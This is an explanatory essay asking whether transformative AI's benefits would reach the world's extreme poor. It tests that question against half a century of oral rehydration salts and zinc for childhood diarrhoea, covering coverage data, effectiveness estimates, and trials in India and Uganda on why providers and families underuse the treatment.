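# Would the benefits of transformative AI reach the world's poorest people?

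## What is assumed about AI and the world's poorest people?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers any system or group of systems that has an effect of that size, whatever its design. Many people who forecast such AI expect it to bring abundance, including new medicines, cheaper goods and much faster growth. Many also assume that the abundance will reach everyone, which the definition does not guarantee. Low-income countries produce well under 1% of the world's output, so the world economy could be transformed while life in those countries stayed much as it is.

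### Who the poorest are

The World Bank counts people as living in extreme poverty if they live on less than $3 a day. It adjusts this line for local prices, to match what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, associates living below the line with going without basic needs such as food and shelter. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live below it in 2026, or one person in ten, the same share as in 2019.

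About half of the world's poorest people live in eight countries, by Mahler's count: India, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. Of these, only India reduced poverty substantially in the last decade, and poverty rose in five. The World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* reports that in 2023 seven in ten of the extreme poor lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly three-quarters lived in the countryside, and 46% were children under 15. A forecast about the world's poorest people is therefore largely about families in African villages, many of them in countries with a war or a weak government.

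The world's poorest people are a minority even within the developing world. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is about what AI means for 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The number of people in extreme poverty is about a seventh of that. AI could therefore do a great deal for developing countries without helping the extreme poor.

History gives reasons for both hope and doubt that the benefits of AI would reach the poorest people. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million today, and the World Bank's *Poverty* overview attributes most of the fall to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. Yet the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026) reports that global consumption has risen 70% since 1990, with little improvement for people in extreme poverty. This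 contrast is partly due to the definition of extreme poverty, since anyone whose consumption rises above $3 a day leaves the group. The stall in poverty reduction since 2019 is harder to explain this way. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued.

### What could reach them

AI could improve a poor family's life by at least four routes, and forecasts often run them together.

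One way AI could help the world's poorest people is by developing new products, such as vaccines, medicines and drought-resistant seeds, that they can benefit from without owning a phone. But someone has to choose to work on their problems, then make the product, get it approved, pay for it and deliver it. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) puts neglected tropical diseases at roughly 12% of the global disease burden and under 1% of research spending. The research group expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring profitable markets unless someone creates incentives to do otherwise.

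With AI services, a family uses the AI system itself, or a nurse or farm adviser uses it on the family's behalf. An extra copy of the software costs little, but the user needs a device, electricity and a connection, and must speak a language that the system handles well. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a figure of two billion people without internet access.

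AI might also raise poor people's earnings, either by helping them produce more or by speeding up growth so that others hire them and buy from them. The World Bank observes that the only productive asset nearly all poor households own is their own capacity to work. Higher earnings therefore depend on whether AI makes their work more or less valuable.

Finally, a government, company or donor could use part of AI's gains to send money to people who neither use AI nor compete with it. This is one kind of benefit sharing, a term for deliberate arrangements that pass some of AI's gains to people or countries that do not own or build it.

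Success on one of these routes does not guarantee success on another. For example, a country could receive an excellent malaria vaccine and lose its garment factories to automation in the same decade.

The meaning of "reach" also matters. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from merely having the opportunity to benefit. They leave how to achieve this as an empirical question. The public health measure that fits their distinction is coverage, the share of people who need a treatment who receive it. Medicine on a clinic shelf gives nearby children an opportunity to benefit, but it doesn't add to coverage until a child takes some.

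### The diffusion assumption

The strong form of the diffusion assumption is that the benefits of advanced AI will spread to nearly everyone without a special effort to deliver them. Its defenders can point to markets, where prices fall, sellers look for new customers, and useful products reach poor countries without anyone planning it.

A weaker form of the assumption is that the benefits will spread if people work at it. Few would disagree, because this leaves open how much work is needed, by whom and for how long. If a campaign fell short, a defender could always reply that it had not been big enough. The weaker form becomes a testable prediction only if it includes a rough estimate of the effort required and a date by which the benefits will have spread.

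*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a well-known forecast with a timeline. The timeline starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at once. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He then asks whether everyone would have access to the results.

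He is fairly hopeful about health. He thinks five to ten years after powerful AI is a reasonable time for "a good fraction (maybe 50%)" of AI-driven health benefits to spread to "even the poorest countries in the world". As a goal, he suggests that the developing world should by then be substantially healthier than the developed world is today. He offers the 50% as a guess, and it is not quite clear whether he means half of the new treatments or half of the improvement in health that people in rich countries enjoy. A benefit can also reach a poor country without spreading beyond its capital city.

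Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technologies. That is twice the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, which he cites as a precedent. He writes that this growth would lift Sub-Saharan Africa, with about $2,000 of output per person, to China's present level of around $13,000 in 5 to 10 years. Growth of 20% a year turns $2,000 into about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, so only the upper end of his range fits. If the population also grows by nearly 2.5% a year, the rate Mahler reports for countries with high poverty, output per person takes about twelve years to reach China's present level.

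Amodei qualifies both forecasts. He is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent things, because economies involve so many human constraints. He cites "pervasive corruption in both private and public sectors", which worsens poverty and is worsened by it. He also worries that people will refuse effective treatments they distrust and, more broadly, that some will opt out of AI's benefits altogether, though he suspects this problem will fade. He says the health forecast would need "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy" and other areas, and that the growth scenario is "not what happens by default".

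So Amodei mostly holds the weak form, but in places he leans towards the strong one. He thinks some technologies outside medicine, such as those for energy and building, may spread by themselves, as mobile phones spread through Sub-Saharan Africa without philanthropy. He writes of new medicines that "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used", and he counts this as an advantage medicine has over other technologies. Elsewhere in the same essay, he acknowledges that many existing health interventions have still not reached the whole world.

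Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) turns from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks. He repeats that growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, but he no longer links it to poor countries or uses the word "dream". He also describes a new worry, that a growing share of the world's wealth could gather in Silicon Valley, whose economy would run at its own speed and leave the rest of the world behind. When he discusses economic disruption and rapid medical progress, he gives no new figure for how fast health benefits would reach the poorest countries to replace the "maybe 50%" of 2024.

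### Oral rehydration salts and zinc

Existing medicines are a test of the claim that medicines generally get used once they exist. The standard treatment for childhood diarrhoea is one of the best test cases.

Diarrhoea kills mostly through dehydration. Children with severe diarrhoea lose water and salts faster than they take them in, so their blood volume falls, and in the worst cases their circulation fails. Plain water is a poor remedy because it does not replace the salts. Salt water is not much better, because the infections that cause severe diarrhoea can shut down the main way the gut absorbs salt taken alone.

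The cells that line the small intestine have a protein that carries two sodium ions, which can come from common salt, into the cell with each molecule of glucose, a simple sugar. The cell then pumps the sodium out on its far side, towards the bloodstream, and water follows by osmosis, moving to where dissolved substances are more concentrated. This mechanism keeps working even in cholera, which makes the gut release fluid very quickly. A drink with both salt and glucose can therefore get water into a child who is still losing it.

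Oral rehydration salts (ORS) are a packet of salts and glucose that a parent mixes with clean water for the child to drink. The proportions matter because too much sugar would draw water into the gut and worsen the diarrhoea. The formula the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended since 2002 has equal numbers of sodium ions and glucose molecules, and the drink is somewhat more dilute than blood. It also contains potassium, which diarrhoea drains from the body, and citrate, which corrects the acidity that builds up in the blood. ORS replaces the lost fluid but does not stop the diarrhoea. A severely dehydrated child needs a drip.

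The body needs small amounts of the mineral zinc for its immune system and to repair the lining of the gut. Diarrhoea depletes zinc, and poor children often get too little of it in their diets to begin with. A 10-to-14-day course of zinc tablets makes the bout shorter and milder, though researchers understand its mechanism less well than that of ORS. WHO and UNICEF have recommended zinc alongside ORS since 2004.

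### The argument from ORS

Doctors in Dhaka and Calcutta showed in the late 1960s that an oral solution of this kind could treat cholera, and international agencies took it up in the following decade. What has happened since is the basis of an argument against the diffusion assumption:

1. ORS is cheap and simple, and doctors know that it works.
2. After half a century, it still misses most of the children who could use it.
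3. The benefits of transformative AI would meet the same barriers that held ORS back.
4. So nobody can simply assume that those benefits will spread widely among the poorest.

The first premise matters because it rules out the usual explanations for why a good invention fails to spread. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how a family of London barber-surgeons invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died for lack of them. By contrast, the ORS formula is public, any competent manufacturer can make it, and a packet costs cents. The argument is that if something this easy to provide did not reach everyone, we have no better reason to expect that a more expensive or harder-to-use product will.

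Premise 2 rests on household surveys that ask parents what they gave a child who recently had diarrhoea. Much more depends on Premise 3, which is a prediction. The barriers it concerns include what families and health workers choose to do, how supplies get to remote places, who treats the problem as a priority and who pays. Rethink Priorities similarly thinks that medical products from AI would still need working supply chains and trained staff that AI is unlikely to replace fully. *What does AI progress mean for health systems* gives the example of AI screening that finds more patients in a place where drugs and staffed clinics are already short. Those patients then have to wait for treatment, and few of them get better unless the clinics expand too.

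Someone could reject premise 3 for two reasons. ORS may be an unusual case, and AI's benefits may spread more like mobile phones did. Or AI may itself remove the barriers, by planning deliveries, advising parents or inventing a treatment that needs no delivery.

The conclusion is only that the benefits of AI existing and being cheap is not enough reason to believe they will reach the poor. They still might, and the conclusion is compatible with Amodei's guess that half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within ten years, but such a guess needs further support. The argument counts directly against the strong form of the diffusion assumption. It also counts against the weak form only if the governments, UN agencies and donors who promoted ORS made a serious effort and still fell short.

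## How many children get oral rehydration salts and zinc, and what has that achieved?

### From Dhaka to the refugee camps

The doctors who developed ORS wanted a treatment for people whom hospitals could not reach. A drip could already save a cholera patient, but it needed sterile fluid, equipment and trained staff. *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera*, a first-hand account, describes a visit to a police station in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where the officer in charge insisted that his area had no cholera, although the researchers had been treating patients there. The visit convinced them they needed a treatment that could get round "cost, non-availability of supplies, lack of trained personnel and governmental inaction".

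In 1968 Richard Cash and David Nalin, two young researchers at a cholera laboratory in Dhaka, successfully tested a drink of glucose and salts on 29 patients (Bollyky, 2022, *Oral Rehydration Salts, Cholera, and the Unfinished Urban Health Agenda*). The patients drank as much fluid as they were losing. *Mapping geographical inequalities in oral rehydration therapy coverage* (Wiens, Lindstedt and colleagues, 2020) reports that this method could treat 80% of cholera patients without an intravenous drip.

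A much harsher test came in 1971, when war drove millions of people from East Pakistan into India and cholera broke out in the refugee camps. *Oral fluid therapy of cholera among Bangladesh refugees* (Mahalanabis, Choudhuri and colleagues, 1973) reports on 3,703 patients at Bongaon in West Bengal. The team kept its few drips for starting treatment in severe cases and gave everyone else the drink alone. Relatives carried cups of it to the sick from central drums, according to RAND's *An Affordable Diarrhea Treatment Could Save Thousands of Children's Lives* (2024). About 3% of patients died, while a visiting doctor judged that as many as 30% could have died in such conditions.

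The 30% was one doctor's estimate of what might have happened, so the tenfold difference does not measure the drink's effect. The camps are better evidence that untrained relatives could give the treatment. Many doctors doubted this, and *Miracle cure for an old scourge* (2009), an article in WHO's *Bulletin*, describes how Mahalanabis and a WHO colleague struggled for years to persuade them.

### How far deaths have fallen

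Accounts of ORS often start from five million child deaths from diarrhea a year. For example, *Elimination of diarrheal mortality in children* (Santosham, Duggan and Glass, 2019) describes a fall from more than 5 million to about 500,000. Bollyky traces the higher figure to an estimate by WHO officials in the 1970s.

Later research suggests that this starting point is too high for 1980. *Drivers of the reduction in childhood diarrhea mortality 1980-2015* (Black, Fontaine and colleagues, 2019) uses death registers and "verbal autopsies", in which interviewers ask relatives about the symptoms before a death. It estimates that diarrhoea killed 2.7 million children under five in 1980 (with a plausible range of 2.2 to 3.1 million), 2.0 million in 1990 and about 526,000 in 2015. UNICEF's *Market update* (2026) gives 374,000 for 2024.

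Deaths have therefore fallen by about 86% since 1980, or by about 93% if the starting figure is five million. They fell even though the number of children in the world grew by more than a quarter between 1980 and 2015. Deaths from diarrhoea have also fallen faster than deaths from the other big killers of young children. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that between 2000 and 2024 the death rate from diarrhoea at ages 1 to 59 months fell by 75%, compared with 63% for pneumonia and 41% for malaria.

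These numbers are less exact than they look. Low-income countries have 31% of the world's deaths of children under five but supply only 14% of the data points used in the UN estimates, so statisticians fill many gaps with models.

Deaths were also falling before ORS was in general use. On the trend Black and colleagues calculate, diarrhoea killed 3.9 million young children in 1967, and the annual toll had dropped by nearly a third by 1980, when they put ORS coverage at zero. Some of the later decline would probably have happened without ORS.

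### Current coverage

Most published figures use one of two measures. One counts children with diarrhoea who get ORS, with or without zinc, and the other counts only those who get both.

A little under half of children with diarrhoea get ORS. UNICEF's *Diarrhoea remains a leading killer of young children* reports that in 2022 coverage was 42% among children from the poorest fifth of households in their countries and 48% among those from the richest fifth. Only about 22% get ORS and zinc together, according to UNICEF's market update. The target for 2030 under Child Survival Action, an international initiative, is 70%.

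Coverage rose fastest at the beginning. Lenters, Das and Bhutta (2013), in *Systematic review of strategies to increase use of oral rehydration solution*, cite estimates that the share of children with diarrhoea who got ORS or a recommended home-made fluid rose from about zero in 1982 to 32% in 1988. Use of ORS then stayed near 30% for years. In the 50 countries that Black and colleagues studied, it rose from 29.5% in 2000 to 44.1% in 2015, or about one percentage point a year.

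Sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the extreme poor live, has moved more slowly. Its ORS coverage rose from 34% in 2012 to 40% in 2022, and at that pace would take another fifty years to reach 70%. Coverage with both ORS and zinc was only 18%. Countries in the region vary widely. Our World in Data (2026) reports that fewer than one in five children with diarrhoea get the treatment in Chad and Cameroon, compared with about 85% in Sierra Leone.

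The gap between rich and poor households is surprisingly small. If the poorest fifth caught up with the richest fifth tomorrow, more than half of their children with diarrhoea would still go without ORS. Household wealth therefore explains only a little of the shortfall, at least within countries. (The richest fifth of households in a very poor country may still be poor by world standards.)

### What the surveys measure

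In the household surveys behind these figures, interviewers ask mothers or other caregivers whether each child under five has had diarrhoea in the past two weeks. If so, they ask whether the child got ORS, either from a packet or as a ready-made drink. WHO's *Children with diarrhoea receiving oral rehydration solution (ORS) (%)* defines coverage as the share of children with diarrhoea who got ORS.

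This method relies on the caregiver's memory and idea of what diarrhoea is. A mother may forget a mild bout or be unsure what was in a drink a shopkeeper sold her. A child who fell ill the day before the interview also counts as untreated, even if the family buys ORS the day after the interview.

A bigger problem is that the surveys do not record how ill the child was, as Our World in Data notes. Most bouts of diarrhoea pass without much danger. *Quantifying risks and interventions that have affected the burden of diarrhoea* (Troeger, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 48 in every 100,000 episodes among young children in 2017 were fatal. Under WHO guidance, as Our World in Data explains, a child who is not dehydrated can be treated at home with salty fluids such as rice water or chicken stock. So a child who did not get ORS may still have had suitable care.

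In principle, a country could give ORS to every dehydrated child and still report coverage below 50%. Coverage can also overstate treatment, since a child who took a few sips on the fourth day counts as treated. Among children in real danger, coverage would be higher than the published figure if parents save ORS for bad cases, and lower if the sickest children live furthest from a clinic or shop. The surveys don't show which is true, so they are more useful for comparing places and years than for counting how many children went without treatment they needed.

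### How well ORS prevents death

UNICEF's market update states that ORS and zinc could prevent up to 93% of deaths from diarrhoea if every child had them. A 2010 review of community studies of ORS estimated that treatment reduced children's risk of dying by the same percentage. GiveWell's *Oral Rehydration Solution (ORS) and Zinc* (2023) notes that the review's estimate depends on three studies, all in South or Southeast Asia, none of which assigned children to treatment at random. Villages that took up ORS might have differed from their neighbours in other ways that kept children alive.

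GiveWell, which evaluates charities, therefore lowers the 93% estimate to about 60%. It takes off 20% because the studies were not randomised, then 20% of the remainder because the results may not apply in other places or to children who start treatment late. The sizes of these discounts are judgement calls, and GiveWell's range for the effect is 37% to 75%.

A large randomised trial would answer the question, but GiveWell knows of none in a community setting and doubts that anyone will run one. Researchers could not ethically withhold a treatment they have good reason to think saves lives. If one episode in 2,000 is fatal, a trial would also need to follow something like 100,000 episodes to reliably detect a 60% reduction in deaths.

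The evidence from hospitals is better. A review of 17 trials with 1,811 participants found that oral treatment failed to rehydrate about four more patients in every hundred than a drip did. Since dehydration is the usual cause of death and ORS reverses it nearly as well as a drip, nobody seriously doubts that ORS prevents deaths, but it is uncertain how many it prevents when a parent mixes it at home.

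The evidence that zinc saves lives is weaker than the evidence for ORS. A review of 33 trials found that zinc may shorten diarrhoea but could not determine whether it reduces deaths, and GiveWell assumes that adding it to ORS saves no extra lives. *The Lives Saved Tool (LiST) as a model for diarrhea mortality reduction* (Fischer Walker and Walker, 2014) instead uses a figure of 23% fewer deaths. If GiveWell is right, the 22% coverage for the combined treatment overstates the problem, because a child who gets only ORS already has most of the protection.

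The number of deaths that ORS could still prevent depends heavily on whether it prevents 93% or 60% of deaths among children who take it. Suppose that 45% of children with diarrhoea get ORS and that they are as ill as the others. At 93%, nearly all of today's deaths are among untreated children, and giving ORS to everyone would prevent about 330,000 of the 374,000 deaths. At 60%, it would prevent about 170,000. Troeger and colleagues used a different method and attributed 58% of the deaths in 2017 to low use of ORS, a share between these two estimates.

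The same arithmetic casts doubt on a popular estimate of how many lives ORS has saved. Bollyky puts the total at 50 million, and *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives* (Sachar and Hirschhorn, 2019) puts it at upwards of 50 million. That would average about a million a year since the late 1960s. But in 1990, when about 2 million young children died of diarrhoea and coverage was around 30%, even the 93% figure implies that ORS saved fewer than 800,000 young children. The popular estimate also includes adults, and ORS may have saved more children than this calculation implies if parents gave it mainly to the sickest. Still, a total in the low tens of millions fits the data better.

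### Why deaths fell

Black and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the decline was due to ORS and how much to other changes. They used the Lives Saved Tool, a computer model that multiplies the effect of each health measure by the change in its coverage. Fischer Walker and Walker give the example of a country with 10,000 diarrhoea deaths a year. A vaccine that halves a child's risk of dying from diarrhoea and reaches half of the children would reduce deaths to 7,500. The model then applies the next measure to the remaining 7,500 deaths, so that it never counts the same life twice.

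The results for 50 low- and middle-income countries, grouped by type of measure, are as follows:

| Share of the modelled fall in deaths | 1980–2000 | 2000–2015 | 1980–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORS | 58% | 31% | 36% |
| Zinc and other treatments | 4% | 18% | 11% |
| Rotavirus vaccine | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Nutrition, including breastfeeding and vitamin A | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| Water, sanitation and handwashing | 8% | 12% | 12% |

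ORS did more than any other single measure, though nutrition improvements combined did slightly more. The vaccine against rotavirus, a major cause of severe diarrhoea in children, made a small contribution, partly because it arrived late. Its coverage rose from zero in 2000 to about a quarter by 2015.

These are shares of the modeled fall in the death rate, which was 56% in these countries, while the actual fall was 80%. If ORS contributed nothing to the rest of the decline, it accounts for about a quarter of the actual fall. Black and colleagues took their estimate of ORS's effectiveness from the same 2010 review that GiveWell discounts, so its share would be smaller still if ORS prevents closer to 60% of deaths than 93%.

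Troeger and colleagues estimate that ORS had a much smaller effect. They used the Global Burden of Disease study, a separate set of worldwide health estimates, and found that the death rate from diarrhoea fell by 70% between 1990 and 2017. They estimate that wider use of ORS lowered the rate by only 6.9%, compared with 13.3% for better sanitation and 9.9% for a decline in wasting (being dangerously thin).

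The estimates differ partly because a comparison that begins in 1990 misses the years when ORS use grew fastest. Dates cannot explain all of the difference, because an earlier Global Burden of Disease analysis estimated ORS's contribution at about 7% for 2000 to 2016, while Black and colleagues' model gives 31% for nearly the same years. Black and colleagues could not explain this gap, but suspect a difference in the coverage data or the methods.

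Children in poor countries get diarrhoea almost as often as they did decades ago, but far fewer die of it, which is some evidence that treatment played a larger role. Cleaner water and better toilets should mainly reduce the number of bouts, so they are unlikely to explain most of the fall in deaths. Better nutrition could explain much of it, because well-fed children are more likely to survive. ORS was probably one of the two or three main causes of the decline, accounting for between a tenth and a third of it.

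### A success or an unfinished job

Santosham and colleagues call the fall in deaths "extraordinary", which seems right. ORS reached hundreds of millions of poor families in countries that had not yet become rich or built water pipes. The poorest households use it almost as much as the richest, so it is a clear counterexample to the claim that useful inventions never reach the poor.

The same editorial calls for eliminating "the last half million deaths", and RAND quotes Zachary Wagner, an economist who studies the treatment, as saying that "almost no kids should be dying from this". More than half of children with diarrhoea do not get the treatment, which costs cents. Even on the cautious estimate of its effectiveness, wider use could save about 170,000 children a year.

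Getting ORS and zinc to the children who still go without them may not be easy. UNICEF reports that half of all under-five deaths occur in countries the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict, which have only a quarter of the world's births. Delivering anything there is difficult. But war and remoteness cannot explain why most children in the richest fifth of households also go without ORS.

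Most children who could use ORS therefore still don't get it, though the majority is narrow when ORS is counted without zinc, and many of those children had mild cases. The pace is more troubling for forecasts such as Amodei's, which predict when health benefits will reach the poorest countries. ORS went from almost no use to roughly 30% of cases within a decade, but more than thirty years later, in 2022, it had still not reached half.

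## Why do families and health workers not use a treatment that costs cents?

Even in places where most children with diarrhoea go without ORS, most people have heard of it. In Bauchi, a state in north-eastern Nigeria, about 76% of people know of the treatment but only 35% of children with diarrhoea get it, according to IPA's *The Impact of Home-Based Distribution of Preventive Diarrhea Treatment Kits in Nigeria*. (IPA, or Innovations for Poverty Action, is a research organisation that tests anti-poverty programmes.) In India, more than 85% of women had heard of ORS by 2016, when about half of children with diarrhoea got it, as Wagner, Zutshi and colleagues note in *Pre-analysis plan for "What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?"*

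Ezezika, Ragunathan and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers and facilitators to implementation of oral rehydration therapy*, reviewed 55 studies from 23 countries and found that problems with supply, knowledge, acceptability and cooperation between organisations hinder its use. A health ministry cannot learn from this list which problem is the biggest, and only five of the 55 studies were randomised trials.

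Two experiments led by Zachary Wagner come closer to an answer, one with health workers in India and one with families in Uganda. Both deal largely with demand-side barriers, the reasons people do not seek, buy or use something that is available.

### The know-do gap

More than 60% of Indian children with diarrhoea saw a health provider in 2016, but only 58% of those children got ORS. Many children therefore see someone who could treat them but leave without the treatment.

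Many providers in India seem to know that they should give ORS to a child with diarrhoea, but don't give it. Researchers measure this know-do gap by asking providers what they would prescribe for an imaginary sick child, then comparing the answer with what they do for a real or apparently real patient. *Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care* (2024), a summary of the India experiment by NIH, the US agency that funded it, reports that 86% of providers said before the experiment that they would give ORS to a child with diarrhoea. When someone who seemed to be an ordinary parent asked for advice, 28% did.

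There is a similar gap in Africa. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2013 to 2015 on health facilities in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Nigeria, where observers watched providers treat sick children. In tests, 77% of the providers recommended ORS or a drip for a dehydrated child, but only 51% of the children diagnosed with dehydration in the consultations got either one. The 51% is imprecise because only 108 children had that diagnosis. Unlike many of the children in household surveys, though, these children had already been judged dehydrated by a health worker.

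Some providers do not know the right treatment. In the same study, 95% of providers in Congo recommended the right fluids, compared with 64% in Nigeria. Part of this difference arose because interviewers in Congo read out a list of possible treatments and interviewers in Nigeria did not. *Antibiotic dispensing behaviors for pediatric diarrhea* reports that most of the village doctors interviewed in rural Bangladesh routinely gave antibiotics because they believed these were the best and quickest cure. Some did not know that metronidazole, a drug they often gave, is an antibiotic.

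Better training would help people like these. It would do less for a provider who can already name the right treatment.

### Separating three causes in India

Researchers had three main explanations for why providers who knew about ORS did not give it. Providers might think parents want something else. They might earn more from other medicines, since antibiotics bring in nearly twice the profit. Or they might have no ORS when a patient needs it, which is called a stock-out.

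The causes tend to occur together, so watching ordinary consultations would not show which explanation is right. A pharmacist with no ORS in stock, for example, may also earn a good profit on antibiotics and have customers who ask for them. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) therefore varied one cause at a time.

The researchers hired 25 actors to pose as fathers and sent them to more than 2,000 private providers, including clinics and pharmacies, in 253 medium-sized towns in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and Karnataka, which is richer than average. Each actor described a two-year-old at home with diarrhoea and no sign of a bacterial infection, so antibiotics were the wrong treatment. The providers did not know which visitors were actors. Because the child's illness was the same in every version of the story, sicker children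 or more anxious parents could not explain differences in what the providers gave.

The actors used four scripts, and chance decided which one each provider heard:

- The father wanted ORS, and showed the provider a photo of a packet.
- The father wanted antibiotics, and showed a photo of those.
- The father had no preference and asked what to give.
- The father had no preference, but said that he would buy the medicine somewhere else.

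Comparing the first script with the third shows how much a parent's stated preference matters. Comparing the fourth with the third shows how much the profit on a sale matters, because a provider earns nothing from medicine that the father buys elsewhere. To test the effect of stock-outs, the researchers also gave a six-week supply of ORS to every provider in a randomly chosen half of the towns.

When a father asked for ORS, the share of providers who prescribed or sold it rose from 28% to 55%. The free supplies raised the share by 7 percentage points on average, and by 17 points at clinics that sell medicine instead of writing a prescription. Removing the profit motive had no effect on average, though it raised the share by 9 points at pharmacies.

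The result for profit does not rule out financial motives in general. In *Study finds cause of puzzling low use of diarrhoea cure*, Manoj Mohanan, one of the researchers, says economists often expect financial incentives to be a major factor in what providers do. The fourth script removed only one such incentive, the profit on that day's medicine. A provider who gives antibiotics because he thinks parents expect them, and fears losing those parents to the clinic next door, also has a financial motive. The researchers' plan for the trial cites evidence that private providers worry more than public ones about pleasing patients, possibly for this reason.

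Results may also differ between countries. The same plan describes experiments by Currie and colleagues in China, which also used actors. There, patients' preferences had little effect on whether doctors overprescribed antibiotics, and doctors overprescribed only when they stood to gain financially.

### How much of the shortfall each cause explains

Wagner and colleagues estimate that 42% of the total shortfall in ORS prescribing is due to providers' belief that patients do not want ORS, 6% to stock-outs and 5% to financial incentives.

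The increases of 27 and 7 points measure how much prescribing changes when a barrier is removed, while these shares of the shortfall also depend on how common each barrier is. Suppose ending stock-outs raised prescribing by 30 points at clinics that had run out of ORS, but only one clinic in ten had run out. Ending stock-outs everywhere would then raise average prescribing by 3 points. If 60% of children were going without ORS, those 3 points would be a twentieth of the shortfall.

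The researchers therefore combined the results from the actors' visits with surveys of how common each barrier was. Providers thought that only 18% of their patients wanted ORS. The belief that a patient did not want ORS explains so much of the underuse because it was very common and had the largest effect of any barrier.

A campaign that told providers what parents want would probably achieve less than the 42%. According to NIH, about half of parents would prefer ORS, which is far more than 18%. But a well-informed provider would still expect many parents to want something else. A father holding up a photo of the packet also leaves much less room for doubt than a leaflet about what parents in general want. In an interview for Global Health NOW's *Child Diarrhea Has a Cheap and Easy Fix* (2024), Wagner suggests putting up posters that advise parents to ask for ORS, or telling providers that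 more parents want it than they think, but the trial tested neither approach.

The three causes together explain only about half of the shortfall. Even when the father asked for ORS, 45% of providers did not give or prescribe it, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

### Why providers guess wrong

In household surveys, parents in the two states chose ORS more often than any other treatment. But Wagner says in the interview that they do not tell the provider they prefer it.

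Providers often think of ORS as a supplement and assume that a parent who has made the trip wants something stronger. Parents can see that the diarrhoea continues, but they can't see the dehydration that ORS prevents. Many children also dislike it. In Uganda, 62% of caretakers agreed that it "tastes bad so your child won't take it".

A provider could give both ORS and antibiotics, which would at least protect the child from dehydration. Wagner mentions that many may not do this because patients often distrust private providers, who then prescribe a single medicine to avoid looking as if they are running up the bill. A provider who prescribes only one medicine leaves out ORS and gives the drug he thinks the parent came for.

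His guess has some basis. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, surveyed caregivers in India and Kenya, who generally thought well of ORS. But when asked to name the strongest medicine for diarrhoea, 62% of those in India chose antibiotics and 23% chose ORS. A parent can believe that antibiotics are stronger, though, without expecting to be given them. *Parents' expectations for the management of pediatric diarrhea in the clinical setting*, based on interviews with 36 parents and 18 hospital doctors in Bangladesh, reports that most of the parents thought antibiotics superior to other medicines and most did not expect them for diarrhoea. Some of the doctors nevertheless assumed that all parents expected antibiotics.

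Everyday practice does little to correct the mistake. A parent who silently accepts antibiotics appears to have wanted them. Most diarrhoea clears up by itself, so the drug seems to have worked. One village doctor in Bangladesh with 21 years of practice said antibiotics work "faster like magic" for diarrhoea.

*Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the India trial, reports that 70% of providers gave antibiotics to the imaginary child, including 62% of the providers who knew antibiotics were inappropriate. It estimates that giving every provider perfect knowledge would reduce antibiotic prescribing by 6 percentage points, while getting providers to act on what they already know would reduce it by 30 points.

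The follow-up also included a choice experiment, in which 1,189 caregivers chose between hypothetical providers who offered different treatments. LoJacono and Hopper (2025) report in *Provider misperceptions, not knowledge or profit, drive inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in India* that the caregivers did not favour providers who gave antibiotics over those who gave ORS. They also found that antibiotic prescribing fell by 17 points when an actor asked for ORS. If parents choose real providers the same way, providers are giving out the wrong drug to keep customers they would not lose by offering ORS.

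### Price and convenience in Uganda

Families can also treat diarrhoea without seeing a provider if they have ORS at home. *The role of price and convenience in use of oral rehydration salts* (Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2019) tested ways to get ORS into homes in 118 Ugandan villages. Each village had a community health worker, a local person with short training who gives basic care and supplies near people's homes. These workers, part of a programme run by the charity BRAC, normally sold ORS and zinc along with soap, bed nets and other goods.

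A packet of ORS cost about $0.15 and ten zinc tablets about $0.30. Public clinics gave both away, but most families went elsewhere, and more than 70% of those who used ORS before the trial had paid for it.

The researchers randomly assigned the villages to four groups. In the first, they asked the worker to visit every home with a child under five and leave two free packets of ORS and ten zinc tablets per child. In the second, they asked the worker to hand out vouchers that families could exchange for the same supplies at the worker's home. In the third, they asked the worker to visit every home and offer the supplies at the market price. The control group carried on as before. Four weeks later, interviewers asked caretakers whether any child had had diarrhoea and what they had given the child for it.

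| Group | Price of ORS | Where families got it | Households that got the planned offer | Children with diarrhoea given ORS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free home delivery | Free | At home | 60% | 77% |
| Free voucher | Free | Worker's home | 42% | 74% |
| Home sales | $0.15 a packet | At home | 19% | 64% |
| Control | Usually market price | Shop, worker or clinic | – | 56% |

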